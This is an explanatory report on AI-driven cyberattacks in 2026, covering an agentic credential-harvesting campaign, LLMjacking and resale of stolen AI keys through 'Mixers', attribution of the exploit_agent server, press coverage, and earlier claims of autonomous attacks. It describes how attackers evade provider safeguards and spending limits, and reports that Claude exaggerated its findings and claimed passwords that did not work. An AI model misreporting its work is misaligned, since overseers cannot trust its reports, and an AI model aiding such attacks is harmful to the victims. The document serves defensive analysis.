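| Writing the prompt | The attacker | Probably |
| Building the scanning and harvesting system | The chatbot, on the attacker's instructions | Yes |
| Scanning and collecting credentials | The agents | Yes |
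| Fixing errors and changing addresses | The agents | Yes |
| Selling or using the credentials | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column is partly guesswork because the accounts don't give a starting time. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* that the attackers compromised a cloud resource, then planned, built and executed the campaign in less than six hours. The six hours seem to start with the planning. If so, they leave out the time spent compromising the cloud resource, and the attackers' total working time may have been days.

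The accounts also differ on supervision. SiliconANGLE reports that the repairs and address changes ran without an operator, while CyberInsider writes only that the agents did not need *continuous* human input. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions "little manual input". The attacker may therefore have stepped in occasionally. The campaign is also poor evidence of how long the agents could have run unaided, because it was short enough for one person to watch from start to finish.

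### The victims and the investigation

Google gives the number of stolen third-party credentials only as "thousands". These belonged to people or organisations other than the one whose cloud the attacker had taken over, so there were two sets of victims. ITPro, CyberInsider and SiliconANGLE don't name any of the victims or say how many organisations the credentials came from. One poorly secured server can hold dozens of credentials, so the total could be thousands of organisations or a hundred.

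It would also help to know how many of the credentials still worked, because any bulk collection contains many old passwords and cancelled keys that a thief can't do much with.

Mandiant's investigators traced the campaign to a suspected financially motivated actor, according to SiliconANGLE. "Actor" can mean one person or a group in such reports, but The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) calls the attacker a hacking group.

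The accounts don't describe how Mandiant did the tracing, but it probably helped that the framework's agents ran on a victim's machines. The victim could give investigators access to whatever the attacker had left there, which would explain how Google learned about the prompt and the playbooks. With exploit_agent, the analysts depended on the operator leaving a server open.

Working from a victim's cloud also helped the attacker because the scans came from a legitimate organisation's addresses, which other companies' defences were less likely to block. dev.ua's *Hackers are creating AI frameworks for mass credential theft*, which retells a BleepingComputer article, says the traffic passed through other compromised cloud environments. ITPro and SiliconANGLE both say it came from the first victim's own addresses, and they are probably right, since dev.ua's version has been translated.

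### Why the campaign was a different kind of attack from exploit_agent

Unlike exploit_agent, the agents in the six-hour campaign did not derive new exploits from patches. They collected secrets that were already within reach.

Suppose someone at the school saved a backup of the website's settings, including the password to the database of marks, in a folder that anyone can open. A harvesting program can steal that password without understanding the school's software, just by looking where people often leave such files. It can do the same at 100,000 other websites.

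The agents probably did more than open unprotected folders, though. They scanned for vulnerabilities, and John Hultquist called the case a "mass exploitation campaign" in his statement to The Hacker News, so some of the credentials may have come from servers that the agents broke into through known flaws. None of the accounts describes the agents developing their own exploit. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers found the campaign significant for its speed and independence rather than for any new hacking technique.

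The two kinds of attack require different responses from the victim. Installing updates promptly protects the school from exploit_agent, but it doesn't stop a harvester from taking the database password through the open folder. A stolen password still works after an update, so the school has to discover the theft and change the password.

### What Google means by "offensive agentic harvesting"

Criminals have traditionally collected passwords in bulk with **infostealers**, malicious programs that copy the passwords saved on an infected computer and send them to the operator. They spread these programs as widely as they can, for example by hiding them in pirated games, and wait for people to install them. They then sell the stolen data in bundles, one per infected machine, and leave much of the sorting to the buyers.

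Mitchell's article on live operations quotes Google as describing "a transition from passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". An endpoint is a device that someone uses directly, such as a laptop. Infostealers are passive because the criminal has to wait for a victim to install one. In agentic harvesting, the agents search for systems with something to steal and choose their next step based on what they find.

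The targets also change from a pupil's laptop, which holds that pupil's passwords, to servers, which may hold the keys to a company's database, payment service and cloud account. *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026), The DFIR Report's analysis of another harvesting operation, lists stolen keys for all of these, as well as for messaging services and services that connect to bank accounts. Keys for AI platforms were the largest category.

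Google's sentence begins with "This operation", and Mitchell doesn't make clear which operation that is. It may be the six-hour campaign or Recon, a system Google's analysts found on an exposed server in a separate investigation. According to CyberInsider, Recon's folders contained instruction and memory files for agents, and the system later appeared as a dashboard that could organise more than 23,800 stolen secrets and check whether they still worked. Recon fits the phrase "agentic harvesting" at least as well as the six-hour campaign does. Several articles describe the two cases side by side, but the 23,800 figure doesn't measure what the six-hour attacker stole.

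The contrast with infostealers is also slightly overstated. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* describes a trade already moving from collecting as much as possible towards more organised work, with programs taking over tasks such as sorting and validation. It attributes the change to economic pressure. People reuse passwords less and often need a second proof of identity to log in, so a stolen password is worth less, while crowded markets have cut the profit on each sale. Criminals therefore had reasons to look for better credentials and check them before selling, whether or not they had AI agents.

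### A new capability or a faster old one

Attackers were harvesting credentials from servers on a large scale before they had AI agents. In 2024, Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, described extortionists who had scanned more than 230 million targets for exposed settings files. They too ran their scans from cloud accounts they had broken into.

A campaign that Cisco Talos analysed in 2026 is an even closer comparison. The attackers exploited React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used set of tools for building websites, and ran a script on each server to collect its passwords and keys. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Cisco's researchers as saying that "no further manual interaction is required" once the attackers have identified their targets. The figures in the title of VPNCentral's *React2Shell attacks hit 766 Next.js hosts in 24 hours* work out at about 32 servers an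 hour. A conventional script can therefore steal credentials quickly and without supervision.

The six-hour campaign may have worked at a faster rate, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be more than 330 an hour. Cisco counted servers, though, and each may have held many credentials.

The more important difference is that the six hours included building the system. Hypothetically, a programmer might spend two weeks writing and testing a harvesting script that then runs for five hours. If an agent writes an equivalent script in an hour, the harvest still takes five hours, but the whole job takes six hours instead of two weeks. When the next serious flaw becomes public, the programmer may need another week to adapt the script, while an attacker using the agent could be ready the same day.

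The preconfigured playbooks weaken this comparison because some of the preparation was already done. A criminal with a finished script from an earlier campaign could also start within minutes. The comparison is much weaker if the playbooks contained detailed instructions for this credential theft rather than general advice, but the press accounts don't describe their contents.

The repair work comes closest to a new capability, because a script can recover from errors only in ways its author planned. An agent might also recognise a password in an email that says "same as last year but with a 7", which a script searching for standard patterns would miss. That would be a much clearer advance, but neither ITPro nor CyberInsider reports that the agents found secrets a script could not have found.

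Credential harvesting also suits agents because each target is separate, so one mistake doesn't spoil the rest, and a quick test shows whether a stolen key works. The DFIR Report counted more than 900 confirmed compromises in the Bissa operation, whose operator used AI coding agents to help troubleshoot and run it. Although well over 99.9% of the millions of targets scanned yielded no confirmed break-in, the operation still produced a large haul. Breaking into a particular bank is harder to automate because there may be only a few ways in, and a clumsy attempt can alert the staff.

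Mitchell's article on agentic AI reports that Google described the shift as incremental, with attackers adding AI to methods they already used. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) makes the stronger claim that individuals kept up campaigns against several victims, work that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. ITPro likewise writes that the six-hour attacker reached a scale and speed usually associated with bigger groups, but it is unknown how many people took part or how skilled they were.

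A faster version of an old attack can still be a serious problem for defenders. Hultquist expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". If the agents had started at 10 p.m., they would have finished before 4 a.m., and a company whose staff read security alerts at 9 a.m. would have learned of the theft more than five hours after it ended.

Longer campaigns can collect much more. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports a ten-day harvest that averaged about 1,900 servers a day, roughly two and a half times the one-day total in Cisco's case. The difference is weak evidence that AI raised the rate, because an attacker with more machines can scan faster without any AI. In this campaign, the victims bore most of the cost.

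## Stolen access to AI models and its resale

Someone with a stolen AI key, like those taken in the Bissa operation, can run AI models at the key owner's expense. Security researchers named this practice **LLMjacking** in 2024, after cryptojacking, in which intruders secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Google covered the practice on 2 November, two weeks before its report on exploit_agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated that year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport.

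### Why attackers want other people's accounts

AI companies charge programs by the token, a short piece of text that is usually less than a word. An agent uses far more tokens than a person chatting does, because a model remembers nothing between calls and the framework has to send the history of the job again each time. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to test the school's website, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of commands and results. The first call contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000. The total is

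2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens

for one attempt on one website. Frameworks with a shared map, such as ARTEX, need fewer, but an attacker with a thousand targets still needs a great many.

Hackers steal access to AI models both to avoid paying for it and because AI companies close the accounts of customers they catch hacking. In May, Google described how two groups with links to China were getting accounts in bulk. One tried to use a script that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The other pooled accounts from several AI companies behind a single relay.

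A stolen key hides an attacker better than a new account does, because the AI company's records show the name and payment details of the customer it was stolen from. The attacker doesn't have to supply a card that investigators could trace, and loses little if the company cancels the key.

### From a leaked key to a monthly subscription

The crudest method is to get a company's customer-support chatbot to write code. More serious thieves target the accounts behind such chatbots. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), they most often got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential. A cloud account can be worth more than a single AI key because its holder may be able to switch on AI services and create new keys. A company can therefore get a large AI bill even if it doesn't use AI. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals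 hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that several victims had never activated the services the attackers used.

Other thieves search public code, where programmers sometimes leave keys by mistake. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a group that tested such keys by requesting a single token of output. The victim's security tools missed these tests, probably because they cost almost nothing and looked like ordinary use. Another group, which Google calls UNC6993, used a fake sign-up page to get AI users to hand over the credential for their current session, which worked without a password or a second proof of identity.

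The thief can use the access or sell it to what Google calls an **LLM Mixer**, a service that pools stolen keys and sells their use to subscribers. The Mixer uses one of the keys to send each subscriber's request to an AI company, then passes back the answer. The AI company bills the key's owner. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has started to see a division of labour between the people who break in and those who run the Mixers.

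The best-documented Mixer, Jet Night, advertised unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) gives $100 to $250 as the typical price of a legitimate equivalent, so the discount was between 40% and 76%. It was probably larger for heavy users, since legitimate plans usually limit usage. Jet Night's operators announced outages on Telegram, much as an ordinary company would.

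Google believes that Jet Night needs stolen keys to make a profit. Unit 42, which calls such services "transfer stations", says an operator can't make money by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount. Besides using stolen keys, operators can cut their costs by collecting free trials or sharing one subscription among many customers.

Demand seems to be growing. Mitchell reports that average black-market prices for accounts with Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools more than doubled in 2026. Prices may have risen partly because better models make each account more useful. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on.

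Some of the buyers are attackers. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an automated hacking tool whose buyers enter stolen keys, set a spending limit and supply a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which the security company Bitsight could not verify. But many buyers may only want a cheap chatbot. David has seen many offers on Reddit of "unlimited premium AI" for around $20 a month, and people who accept them may not ask where the access comes from. The size of the resale trade is therefore a poor measure of how much hacking it supports.

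### What the victims lost

In some intrusions, Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Google chose to publish these large cases, but Duggan points out that it gave neither the number of victims nor their combined losses, so nobody can calculate an average loss.

In the Jet Night case, the service passed nearly $1 million in charges to one victim, and an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. The charges probably built up over a longer period than that. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) puts the two figures together, as Duggan does, which makes it look as if the victim lost $1 million in eight hours. That would be about $2 a call, which is high for an average call. And if Google had seen a loss of $1 million in eight hours, it would probably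 have given that as its one-day figure instead of $100,000.

Jet Night probably earned much less than its victim lost. It would need to sell almost 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to take in $1 million.

Stolen access can hurt small organisations more relative to their size. IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions a startup that normally spent $180 a month and was billed $82,000 for two days. Duggan describes a non-profit whose stolen key was used to run up about $600,000 in AI charges over three weeks. The victims may have lost less than these amounts if the providers agreed to cancel fraudulent charges.

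### The exposed GitHub token

Some intruders also want the machines that run AI models. Google's September edition described a case that began with an exposed personal access token for GitHub. This kind of token works like a password that a programmer gives to a program, and is unrelated to the tokens AI companies count. Anyone who finds it can do whatever the program was allowed to do.

The intruder used the GitHub token to get into the victim's cloud environment. Mitchell doesn't explain how, but programs that publish code often hold credentials for the cloud where the code runs. The intruder switched on AI services for businesses, installed tools for reaching the models and started rented machines, then tried to get a higher quota of graphics chips, which run most AI models.

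Cloud companies limit how many of these chips a customer can rent. The attempt to raise the limit suggests that the intruder wanted more than a service billed by the token. With enough chips, someone can run a downloaded model unobserved at the victim's expense. The intruder could also have rented the hardware to other criminals. But the request was risky, because a cloud company can easily question why a customer who has never used these expensive chips suddenly wants them. Mitchell doesn't report whether the intruder got the chips or how much the victim lost.

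### What an attack costs with and without stolen access

Pogorelec reports that the official service for GLM, a downloadable model, charged $1.12 per million input tokens (the text that goes into the model), while a reseller charged $0.053, about 95% less. The reseller may have run GLM on cheap hardware rather than used stolen keys, but an attacker could pay that price either way.

An attacker can also run a private copy of a model. If a suitable server costs $20 an hour and can process 10,000 tokens a second when several agents share it, it would process the 10.1 million tokens of the school example in about 17 minutes, for $5.61. Both assumptions could be off severalfold, and a server that stood idle half the time would cost twice as much per attempt.

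| How the attacker gets GLM | One attempt | 1,000 attempts | Cost per break-in if 1 in 100 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | $11.31 | $11,312 | $1,131 |
| Private copy on a $20-an-hour server | $5.61 | $5,611 | $561 |
| Reseller | $0.54 | $535 | $54 |
| A key the attacker has already stolen | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The table leaves out the model's answers, which usually cost more per token but are much shorter. It also leaves out the discounts many providers give when a program sends the same text again.

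Without the reseller, this attacker would pay about ten times as much for a private copy or 21 times as much for the official service. At $1,131 per break-in, someone who steals newsletter lists from small websites might lose money. Cutting off stolen access would therefore do most to reduce bulk attacks on targets like the school. John Hultquist similarly argued, in a statement quoted by Sugue, that securing AI accounts would protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

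It would do less to stop attackers with valuable targets. The AI bills for some ARTEX campaigns were modest, which suggests that many of these attackers could pay for their own use.

Frontier models generally cost more than GLM, so attackers who rely on them would lose more if their stolen access were cut off. At ten times GLM's price, the 1,000 attempts would cost about $113,000, and the attacker could not avoid paying by downloading the model. But GLM 5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, so for some kinds of attack, the attacker might lose little capability by switching to an open model.

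Many criminals are already interested in switching to open models. Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August and found that mentions of open models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. exploit_agent used local models as well as frontier ones. Stricter control of keys could push more attackers towards private copies, which would make their AI more expensive but their work harder to observe.

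### What providers do, and what gets past them

Google closes abusers' accounts and uses what it learns from them to improve its models' safeguards. It also suggests that AI companies look for network traffic from the gateways that pool accounts. This should work best against a Mixer that sends all its traffic through a few servers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers get around standard controls by combining stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts with proxies, which pass on requests and hide where they came from.

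A Mixer also combines the requests of many subscribers. An agent's questions about the school's website might reach the AI company among hundreds of requests for help with essays, all sent with the same victim's key. If the company cancels that key, the victim's own programs may stop working, while the Mixer moves its subscribers to another key.

Cloud companies let customers set spending limits and quotas, which Duggan considers among the most useful protections. But customers have to set them themselves, and a business that doesn't use AI has little reason to think of it. Google therefore recommends blocking AI services by default and treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. An intruder with an administrator's credentials might be able to remove the block, but doing so would leave another trace.

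Alerts are weaker than limits because somebody has to read them in time. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, cites a case from CrowdStrike in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* explains that billing delays can hide a loss for hours or days. IBM mentions cases in which bills exceeded the customer's usage cap. Delays in counting usage could explain some of them.

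Attackers can also get around limits on individual accounts by repeatedly replacing the accounts. Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating accounts inside the victim's cloud and deleting them soon after. The attacker also watched the victim's charges on the cloud company's billing page, and so may have known the size of the bill before the victim did.

Many accounts allow usage to grow automatically so that a customer's service keeps running when it gets busy. A strict limit could have saved the startup most of its $82,000, but it could also shut down an online shop's support chatbot on the busiest day of the year.

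## Who was behind the attacks

If exploit_agent ran on stolen keys, the AI companies' records may be little help in identifying its operator. According to Otto, Google's public evidence about the operator comes from Russian-language comments in the code, and its analysts did not name a group or a state.

Comments are notes that programmers leave for human readers, and the computer ignores them. The best-known comment on the server told the user to enter API keys for automatic exploitation in a configuration file. NEWSru.co.il (2026), a Russian-language Israeli site retelling a Politico article, mentions both comments and instructions in such files. Whoever wrote an instruction in Russian presumably expected the user to read Russian. The writer and the user may have been different people, such as a developer and a customer.

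Russian-speaking hackers may come from outside Russia. Millions of people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus speak Russian, and Israel has enough readers of Russian for the news site NEWSru.co.il to publish in the language.

### How investigators attribute an attack

If the school found a webshell on its server, investigators trying to identify who put it there would look for notes or error messages in a particular language. They would trace the machine that sent commands to the webshell, find out who rented it, and compare the script with scripts from other break-ins. They would also try to find out which other organisations the intruder had attacked and what hours they worked.

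Each clue is weak by itself, because people share tools, rent servers abroad and work at night. Attribution becomes convincing when several independent clues agree. In a 2013 report, Mandiant described watching a group it called APT1 connect to the group's attack machines 1,905 times. In more than 97% of cases, the connection came from an address registered in Shanghai and a computer set to simplified Chinese. The language setting alone would have fitted hundreds of millions of people, but together with the addresses and other evidence it led Mandiant to a unit of the Chinese army based in Shanghai.

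A system like exploit_agent makes some of these clues less useful. It can attack at any hour, so investigators can infer little from the attack times about when its owner sleeps. A language model writes the exploits, so they don't reflect a programmer's habits. The server and the AI accounts may still be good leads, but Google has not published what it knows about them.

American intelligence agencies rate how likely a claim is separately from how good the evidence for it is. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, while low, moderate or high "confidence" describes the quality of the sources and reasoning. An analyst can therefore judge a claim likely but have low confidence in that judgement.

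Security companies use labels less uniformly, but the labels can be roughly ordered by strength. "Russian-speaking" refers to the hackers' language, while "Russia-nexus" means they are linked to the country and usually suggests that they serve its government's interests. Google used this stronger label in its May edition, which connected malware containing AI-generated decoy code to "suspected Russia-nexus threat actors". "State-sponsored" is stronger still, and Anthropic used it, with high confidence, for the Chinese group behind the 2025 spying campaign.

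The most specific attributions name an organisation. DomainTools, a company that researches internet infrastructure, reports that on 9 November the French government formally blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for an attack on French supermarkets. Google's statement about exploit_agent, published a week later, is among the least specific.

### How far the comments can be trusted

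Hackers have planted much subtler evidence than a comment. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' Wi-Fi and website. Some researchers thought it resembled the tools of Lazarus, a North Korean group, and others found fragments similar to Chinese groups' code.

The most persuasive clue was a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program, listing the tools used to build it. In the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files, this record exactly matched one from a Lazarus program. The Russian security company Kaspersky then found that the record did not match the rest of the file, which had been built with a newer version of Microsoft's tools than the one listed. Somebody had copied the record to frame Lazarus. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers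 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over this and other attacks.

Kaspersky exposed the forgery because another part of the same file contradicted it. Investigators could test the Russian comments in a similar way, by checking whether the server's language settings, the file edit times and any payment records also suggest a Russian speaker. Google's analysts may have done this, but Otto mentions only the comments.

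Someone planting false evidence would have had to expect the server to be found, or leave it open on purpose. The comment about API keys also has a practical use, which a planted comment wouldn't need. Neither point rules out a false flag, but an ordinary Russian-speaking operator is the simpler explanation.

Russian text on an attacker's server may also have been copied from someone else. CloudSEK examined the tools of a Russian-speaking access broker, a criminal who breaks into organisations and sells the access, and found unmodified copies of public tools and a modified Russian-language script for scanning many websites. Anyone who obtained that script would have Russian text on their server, whatever language they spoke. exploit_agent's operator may similarly have taken the configuration file from somebody else.

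A language model may also have written the comments. In May, Google's analysts concluded that criminals had used AI to write an exploit, partly because the code contained tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). A coding assistant usually answers in the language of the request, so Russian comments from a model would still suggest that someone had written to it in Russian. But they would contain few of the spelling mistakes and odd phrases that help linguists tell a native speaker from a foreigner, so a forger can now produce convincing comments without knowing Russian well.

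A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose Russian speakers run 30% of servers like this one, and half of them leave comments in Russian. Suppose also that 2% of the other operators' servers contain Russian comments through copying, AI or deceit. The probability that a server with such comments belongs to a Russian speaker is then

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 91%

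If AI makes false or accidental Russian comments five times as common, raising their rate from 2% to 10%, the probability that the hackers speak Russian falls to 68%. "Russian-speaking" is still the best guess at either rate. The comments are much weaker evidence that the Russian government was involved. If one in ten of these Russian speakers worked for the Russian state, the probability that the state was behind the server would be about 9% at the lower rate and 7% at the higher one.

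### What the French records suggest

Otto says the evidence about targets came from victim data on the staging server, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Such data can show whom the operator reached or wanted to reach, but not why.

Spies would more typically have targeted ministries and weapons makers. Entertainment sites and schools often run common web software and have few security staff, which suits someone who wants many easy break-ins. The script for deleting rivals' webshells also suggests competition with other criminals. But a government that wanted to spread false stories in France could use a news site. The operator's list of targets may also have been French by chance.

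Russian-speaking criminals commonly avoid victims in Russia and neighbouring countries, where the police might investigate them. French targets are consistent with that habit, but targets in most other countries would be too.

An overlap in sector and date is poor evidence that the records and other French incidents trace back to the same culprit, because so many thieves were already attacking French organisations. Lazzaroni cites figures from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, showing that incidents affected 25 of the country's 30 regional education authorities between July and September 2026. In November the company behind Maileva, a postal-service brand, confirmed the theft of identity data on 22 million people. Lazzaroni says there is no evidence that AI agents carried out these attacks.

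### China, Iran and North Korea

Google's November report also covers hackers it connects with states, who have no known link to exploit_agent. The most important case for the spread of autonomous attacks is a China-nexus group that is building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Otto doesn't name the group or describe the evidence. The word "building" implies that the framework was unfinished, so Google's analysts probably inferred its purpose from the group's history or the framework's design rather than from a list of victims. Chinese groups that used ARTEX, by contrast, could download a finished tool.

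InternetUA, again retelling BleepingComputer, reports that hackers with suspected links to North Korea used a modified version of Claude Code to spread malicious software. The reports give less detail about Iran. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* groups Iran with China and North Korea as countries whose state-linked hackers used AI for espionage, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and job scams.

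The article doesn't match each activity to a country. North Korea is best known for job scams, because its IT workers have taken remote jobs abroad under false names, but Iranian spies have also approached victims with fake job offers.

In a 2025 post, Google described state-backed hackers from the same three countries already trying to use AI for much of this, from reconnaissance and phishing to copying data out of victims' networks. Building an automated framework goes further than asking a chatbot for a better phishing email.

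| Activity | Who was responsible | Motive or sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Probably a Russian speaker | Unknown |
| Automated attack framework under construction | A China-nexus group | Probably state espionage |
| Malicious software spread with a modified Claude Code | Hackers with suspected links to North Korea | Probably state-linked |
| Use of CAIRN against a US aerospace organisation | Otto names nobody | Unknown |
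| Theft of credentials in under six hours | An unnamed person or group | Probably money |

Hackers can be both criminal and state-linked. North Korean state hackers steal cryptocurrency for their government, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged members of the Chinese group APT41, which had spied for the state and also stolen for its own profit. It isn't known whether exploit_agent's operator wanted money, worked for a government, or both.

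### From "Russian-speaking hackers" to "Russian AI bots"

Otto's headline kept Google's wording, "Russian-speaking hackers". A day later, *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* (Stevenson, 2026) described the software as Russian, although Russian was only the language of some comments. Human Events, the conservative American site that published the article, illustrated it with a picture captioned "Google, Putin". Nothing published suggests that the AI models were Russian or that Vladimir Putin's government had any part in the attack.

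The headline of PRO TV Chișinău's *Primul atac cibernetic realizat complet automatizat cu ajutorul AI, raportat de Google* (2026) continues, in translation, "Suspicions point towards Russia", but the article says Google had not established that the attackers acted on Moscow's orders. The Moldovan broadcaster credits the Romanian site Hotnews, whose article has the same phrase about Russia in its web address. Both were retelling Politico's account of Google's report.

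The Lithuanian site 15min reported in *Prancūzija tapo dirbtinio intelekto pagrindu vykdomos programišių atakos taikiniu* that France "became the target" of the attack, although the targets were a set of French websites. The headline's mention of Russian-language code is nearly right, but the editors filed the article under "Russian sabotage". The Jerusalem Post kept "Russian-speaking" in its headline and tagged the article "Russian hackers". Such tags group a story with others about the Russian state, which can suggest a connection that is not in the text.

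The articles by Stevenson and The Jerusalem Post also discussed that month's technology outages, but neither offered evidence that exploit_agent was involved. The Jerusalem Post quoted Gil Messing, Check Point's chief of staff, who suspected malicious intent behind some of the outages. The Associated Press reported that the American government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack.

French coverage exaggerated the attack's success more than its origin. The summary of *Un seuil important a été dépassé* (Leclerc, 2026) states that an AI hacked French sites by itself, whereas Lazzaroni describes only signs that the operator was interested in such sites. Leclerc's headline says the hackers had abandoned the AI, but Google's analysts found an exposed server that its owner may still have been using.

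Some retellings were careful about the attackers' identity. The Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua kept "Russian-speaking" in *Російськомовні хакери здійснили першу повністю автоматизовану ШІ-кібератаку* and explained that the label came from the language of the technical documentation. After years of war with Russia, Ukrainian journalists had more reason than most to write "Russian". Arghire named no country in the headline.

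In Russia, the business daily Kommersant (2026) reported the claim neutrally. Its headline attributes the accusation against "Russian-speaking hackers" to Politico, and its article mentions the Russian text in the configuration file without disputing it. The article also calls the attack "targeted" to distinguish it from the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. The online newspaper Vek left the attackers' language out of its headline and opening sentence, which mention only AI, Google and French websites.

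Kommersant quotes no Russian official, and Lazzaroni quotes no French official about exploit_agent. The Russian government had little to deny, since Google had not accused it. The French government had publicly blamed a foreign state for the supermarket attacks, but to do the same for exploit_agent it would have needed evidence of who the operator worked for, and Google published none.

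## Whether this was the first autonomous attack

Google's claim that this was the first autonomous attack doesn't depend on who ran exploit_agent, but other companies had announced firsts of their own in the year before Google's report, each for a slightly different kind of attack. Which one counts as the first depends on how many steps AI has to carry out alone and whether a person has to approve any of them.

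### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding assistant, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

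A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude then surveyed the organisation's systems, looked for flaws, wrote an exploit and tested whether it would work. It reported its findings and used the exploit to get in only after someone had approved. People also decided whether it could use stolen passwords to reach other systems and which data to copy out.

Anthropic gives timings for two examples. Finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude one to four hours and its operator 2 to 10 minutes. Emptying a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. People supplied roughly 3 to 5 percent of the working time in these examples, less than the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic estimated for the whole campaign. But time is a poor measure of control, since Claude could not proceed until a person approved.

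The approvals were needed so that someone could check Claude's work, because it often exaggerated its results, claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic described these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A spy who may get only one chance at a ministry also needs such checks more than exploit_agent's operator, who could move on to the next website.

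Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The word "largely" makes this compatible with Google's claim a year later. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Klein said the hardest part was building the framework around Claude, which people had done. He thought that without Claude, the work would have taken about ten people. If so, the 10 to 20 percent done by humans was equivalent to the work of one or two people.

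Klein also mentioned that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, which he offered as a small piece of evidence that the hackers were Chinese officials. The schedule is better evidence that the system needed the hackers, because an attack that could run without people could have continued overnight and on weekends.

#### What the critics disputed

Some security researchers thought even "largely" was too strong. Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont told his followers that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things". He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of attackers' machines, that other companies can search for in their own records. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators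 privately with companies and research labs.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, as refusing to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. But Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent is the share of the tactical work that Claude did, not its success rate. That rate was evidently low, since the attackers broke into only a handful of 30 targets and Claude invented many results.

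Jen Easterly, a former head of America's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had intervened, where the model had gone wrong, and which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well. Her questions also apply to exploit_agent. Anthropic published the points at which people gave approval, but the published accounts of Google's case don't include a timeline of any attack.

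MITRE later added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue. The entry describes human operators who "used Claude Code agents" to automate their operations. That is probably the fairest short description, and because it involves human operators, the campaign doesn't conflict with Google's claim to have found the first attack with no human in the loop.

### What attackers automated in early 2026

At the start of 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on AI's risks, concluded that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as TechInformed quotes it. In experiments, AI agents had issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and failed to recover from simple errors.

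The testing company XBOW disagreed, arguing in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks* (Ziegler, 2026) that the survey had looked at general-purpose AI and overlooked systems built for hacking. XBOW's agents attacked real systems every day, with the owners' permission, and had submitted more than 1,060 flaws to HackerOne over two years. In one comparison, they took 28 minutes to match an assessment that had taken a senior tester 40 hours.

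The two positions are compatible. Ziegler wrote that the survey had found fully autonomous attacks to be impossible, but the sentence TechInformed quotes says only that nobody had *reported* one. XBOW's work was also authorised testing with some human review, but its results still make it hard to call exploit_agent a breakthrough in what AI can do. They suggest that by March the main thing missing was a detected case of a criminal using such a system.

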